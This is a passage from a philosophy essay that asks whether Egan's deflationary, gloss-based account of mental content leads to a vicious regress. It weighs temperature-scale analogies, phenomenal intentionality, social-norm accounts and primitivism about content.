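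In the same way, we need empirical research to find out which features of the clause belong to the causal complex it picks out. One candidate is the way sentences follow from one another. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that rain will cancel the match, will usually come to believe there will be no match. This could be a real pattern among the person's states, like the order of the temperatures.

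Egan can then say that to give a gloss, the physiologist only needs to be in a causal complex that leads to writing the word "fly", not to have a thought that already has content. The complex exists and has its effects whether or not anyone describes it, just as water is warm before anyone measures its temperature. A psychologist may later describe the complex as a thought about flies, but the physiologist can write the word without that description. Each gloss can be given without a further one, so no endless series is needed.

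This reply explains how people can produce glosses, but the comparison fails in an important way. Numbers do not depend on the things we measure with them, since 20 would be twice 10 even if nothing were warm. But we specify beliefs with sentences, and "it is raining" can specify a belief only because it means that it is raining. Most philosophers think that language gets its meaning from mental states. If they are right, the sentences Egan uses to describe beliefs get their meaning from beliefs. To avoid this circle, she needs an account of what sentences mean that does not rely on thoughts that are already about things.

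Orlandi also objects that choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit seems more arbitrary than choosing which belief to ascribe to someone, and that it is unclear what a change of scale would be for beliefs. Egan comes closest to an answer when she compares Oscar's "water" thoughts and his twin's "twater" thoughts to readings on two scales, a comparison the *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* rejects.

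Stich's reply to Egan suggests another possibility. He recalls his earlier account, in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, of how we ordinarily ascribe beliefs. On that account, ascriptions are vague, sensitive to context and relative to the observer, and they depend partly on how similar the believer's outlook is to the describer's. Each describer's own language and beliefs would then be the scale. Suppose a villager thinks the sun is a god who rests at night. A fellow worshipper may say the villager believes that the god has gone to rest, and an astronomer may say the villager believes that the sun has set. Either description helps us predict that the villager will light a lamp.

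But descriptions of a belief differ from temperature scales in two ways. The formula F = 1.8C + 32 converts any Celsius reading into Fahrenheit, and a reading on one scale is correct whenever its converted reading is correct on the other. No formula converts the astronomer's description of the villager's belief into the worshipper's, and the villager is right on one description and wrong on the other. Stich's account also doesn't stop the regress, because the scale now consists partly of what someone else believes.

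The way we calibrate scales may help with Orlandi's other question, why "believes it is raining" picks out the right state. The Celsius scale traditionally uses the freezing and boiling points of water as fixed points, and rain and umbrellas could play a similar role for the belief. This works less well for thoughts about justice or the number two, which have no such typical cause. Even the rain case is complicated, since someone who enjoys getting wet will leave the umbrella at home. We therefore have to ascribe many beliefs and desires at once that together make sense of what the person does. Several different sets may do this equally well unless something fixes some of the contents in advance.

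### Starting from conscious experience

Terence Horgan and George Graham think that conscious experience can do this. Their view is a version of phenomenal intentionality, the idea that some mental states are about things because of what it is like to be in them. In a 2012 paper that Egan quotes, they are "fairly optimistic" that only one assignment of contents to a person's internal states meets two conditions:

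1. Conscious states get the determinate contents that their phenomenal character gives them.
2. Every other state gets a content that makes the person's states as a whole highly coherent and rational, both at any one time and over time.

The contents of the conscious states are "anchor points" for the contents of the unconscious ones. For example, seeing a step on a staircase would have its content because of what the experience is like. An unconscious state in the visual system that contributes to the experience might then represent an edge, because that fits with the experience and with what the person goes on to think and do.

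If this is right, the regress stops with the first conscious thinker. The physiologist's thought that there is a fly in front of the frog would be about a fly because of what it is like to have the thought, and nobody else would need to interpret it.

Egan objects to the second condition. She argues that experience doesn't constrain mathematical content, because an electronic filter that presumably has no experiences can compute the same function as part of the visual system. She agrees that experience matters when scientists describe what they want to explain. They describe one stage of reaching, for instance, as coordinating how the hand looks with how it feels. But she sees no reason to think that experience fixes a unique content for unconscious states unless explanatory purposes also play a role.

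Third, she argues that scientists do not assign contents in this way. Gallistel studied how the Tunisian desert ant behaves in the desert, including when it succeeds and fails, and concluded that it represents its position. Suppose an ant walks 30 metres east and 40 metres north of its nest, and an experimenter then carries it 10 metres further east. If the ant has been keeping track of its own movements and has no landmarks, it should walk 30 metres west and 40 metres south, and end up 10 metres east of the nest. A scientist can predict and test this without asking whether ants have experiences. Horgan and Graham's claim is only about humans, but Egan replies that the study of human and animal cognition is continuous, and that many of our perceptual and motor mechanisms probably occur in other animals with only minor differences.

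This is a good argument about unconscious states, but the regress depends on the contents of the interpreter's conscious thoughts. Those fall under the first condition, which Egan explicitly sets aside in this paper. A deflationist could reject the second condition and accept the first. The ant's states would then have content only relative to a gloss, while the scientist's conscious thoughts would have content of their own. Coelho Mollo's reply needs a separate theory of people's thoughts, and this position would supply one. It is incompatible with Egan's 2025 book, which treats the contents of perceptual experiences as a gloss as well.

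Another problem with phenomenal intentionality is that it explains content by consciousness, which is even harder to explain. Neander quotes the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who called the nature of meaning "probably the second hardest puzzle in philosophy of mind" and consciousness the hardest. Neander notes that if consciousness is itself irreducible and inexplicable, the view is still a kind of dualism. The view may also give the wrong contents. Oscar and his twin presumably have the same experiences, so these cannot explain why Oscar thinks about water and his twin about twater.

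### Starting from a shared language

Another possibility is that people's thoughts get their content from their community. Hutto and Myin, who deny that basic minds have any content, say that content arises when certain social norms involving public symbols are in place. As Raleigh describes the proposal, which they attribute to a 2015 paper by Hutto and Glenda Satne, people tend to conform to and copy one another, and they teach and enforce norms. A child might say "fly" when a beetle lands on the table, and adults might correct the child until the child uses the word as they do. Mastering such a practice would make it possible to say, and later think, something true or false about flies.

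Salis describes a similar view that comes from Sellars. When a chimpanzee or a baby who cannot yet speak looks at a pineapple, it is in a state that is undeniably about something. But Salis argues that this directedness is not enough for the full sense of content found in the judgment "right now I see a pineapple in front of me". Content in that sense requires taking part in the practices through which people apply concepts and justify what they say.

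This approach reverses the view that what speakers mean depends on the beliefs they intend to produce. If public language comes first, Egan can use sentences to specify beliefs without presupposing that beliefs are already about things. The approach also suits her better than the other options because, according to Orlandi, she already regards everyday psychology as a social practice that people enforce on one another.

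It is difficult to describe the practice without putting thoughts with content back into it. If the adults correct the child because they think that a beetle isn't a fly, the account is circular again. If they merely frown, repeat the word and smile when the child copies them, we have only described behaviour, and it is fair to ask what makes the child's word mean "fly" and not "undetached fly part". Raleigh sympathises with the general approach but says that Hutto, Myin and Satne give few details. The view also denies full content to infants and animals, which will seem a serious drawback to anyone who thinks the chimpanzee can be wrong about the pineapple.

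A deflationist who accepts the approach also has to be careful in describing brain states. Raleigh argues that once social practice has supplied content, we can ascribe derived content to inner parts too. He uses Dennett's example of an electronic calculator. If its displayed numerals mean something only because people use them in arithmetic, an exact duplicate that formed by chance in outer space would not represent anything. It is still useful to say that one part of a real calculator subtracts and another carries the one. Such descriptions would stop being useful for small enough parts, but Raleigh sees no reason to conclude that descriptions of the larger parts are not genuine or explanatory. He compares the parts' content with that of printed sentences, which is no less determinate for being derived. Egan could accept the comparison as long as the theory of how ink works doesn't have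 to include the printed sentence's meaning.

Egan would need to make a deeper change to her view of people. If a community's norms determine what a person's words and thoughts mean, then a thought has its content whether or not any particular person is trying to explain it. She would have to say that the contents of people's thoughts depend on shared practice, and that only the contents of brain states depend on the purposes of individual theorists.

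### Taking content as basic

Primitivists stop the regress by saying that some states simply have content and that this needs no further explanation. Coelho Mollo attributes this view to Tyler Burge's 2010 work. As Coelho Mollo describes it, the crucial role of representation in successful sciences of the mind is reason enough to accept that representation is real. Physicists accept fundamental entities on similar grounds, without explaining them in terms of something else.

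Philosophers disagree about whether this is dualism. Neander defines a dualist about content as someone who thinks content is fundamental and in principle inexplicable. Coelho Mollo argues that Burge is a naturalist, since his view is compatible with materialism. Part of the disagreement disappears if we distinguish two claims. Scientists can reasonably use a notion that nobody has explained yet, as Miłkowski also argued, and doing so commits them to nothing about its ultimate nature. The claim that there is nothing to explain is much stronger and closer to what Neander calls dualism.

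Only the stronger claim would end the regress for good, but it has problems. Charge is plausibly basic because even very simple things have it, whereas content seems to occur only in certain complicated organisms, and we would like to know why they have it and stones do not. Primitivism also gives us no way to decide between "fly" and "food" except to look at which content the best theory ascribes.

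A deflationist about brain states could still be a primitivist about people's thoughts. Egan could not take this position without giving up much of the motivation for her view, because she thinks positing more unexplained meaning makes no explanatory progress. Realists don't have to accept primitivism either. Piccinini and a co-author propose looking for specific neural representations that explain the puzzling features of mental states, instead of simply ascribing the contents of those states to neural representations in general.

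### Is the regress vicious?

Whether the regress is a problem depends on what the deflationary account is meant to explain. If it is meant to explain how a frog catches flies, the regress is harmless. The people giving the explanation must be able to think, but the same is true of people who explain earthquakes. Physiologists who study digestion also digest, and this does not make their explanations circular. Egan relies on a similar point when she says that an explanation need not be intentional just because scientists describe its target in intentional terms.

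Mace and Roskies ask whether cognitive scientists should study the giving of intentional glosses, and whether a pragmatic account could cover it "without remainder". Egan can say yes to the first question. Scientists could look for the mechanisms that lead a physiologist to write "fly", as they look for the mechanisms of reaching. In the passage of Egan's book that Chirimuuta quotes, our commonsense understanding relies on intentional notions, and the theory has to account for them. But Egan also says there that the theory needs a gloss to show that it has done so. Someone has to supply that gloss for the physiologist, and a critic will ask what makes *that* person's words about the physiologist.

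The regress is vicious if the gloss is meant to explain what it is for anything to be about something. A banknote is money because people treat it as money, and this explains something because treating a note as money is different from being money. Saying that a state is about flies because people take it to be about flies does not explain aboutness, because taking it to be about flies is itself a case of aboutness. The problem is the same whether the series of interpreters is endless, circular or very short.

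Egan could accept this and say that she never offered such an explanation. There would then be causal complexes, some of which produce glosses on others, and no further fact about which of them are really about anything. But her account also relies on explanatory purposes to choose between "food" and "small dark moving thing". If a physiologist's purpose has no determinate content, it is hard to see how it can make the frog's content determinate. The physiologist's causal complex can settle which words go into the textbook, but those words distinguish flies, food and small dark things only if they already differ in meaning. So the deflationist most needs an account of public language that does not begin with thoughts that are already about things. The social approach is the most promising source of one, but its defenders have so far given only a sketch.
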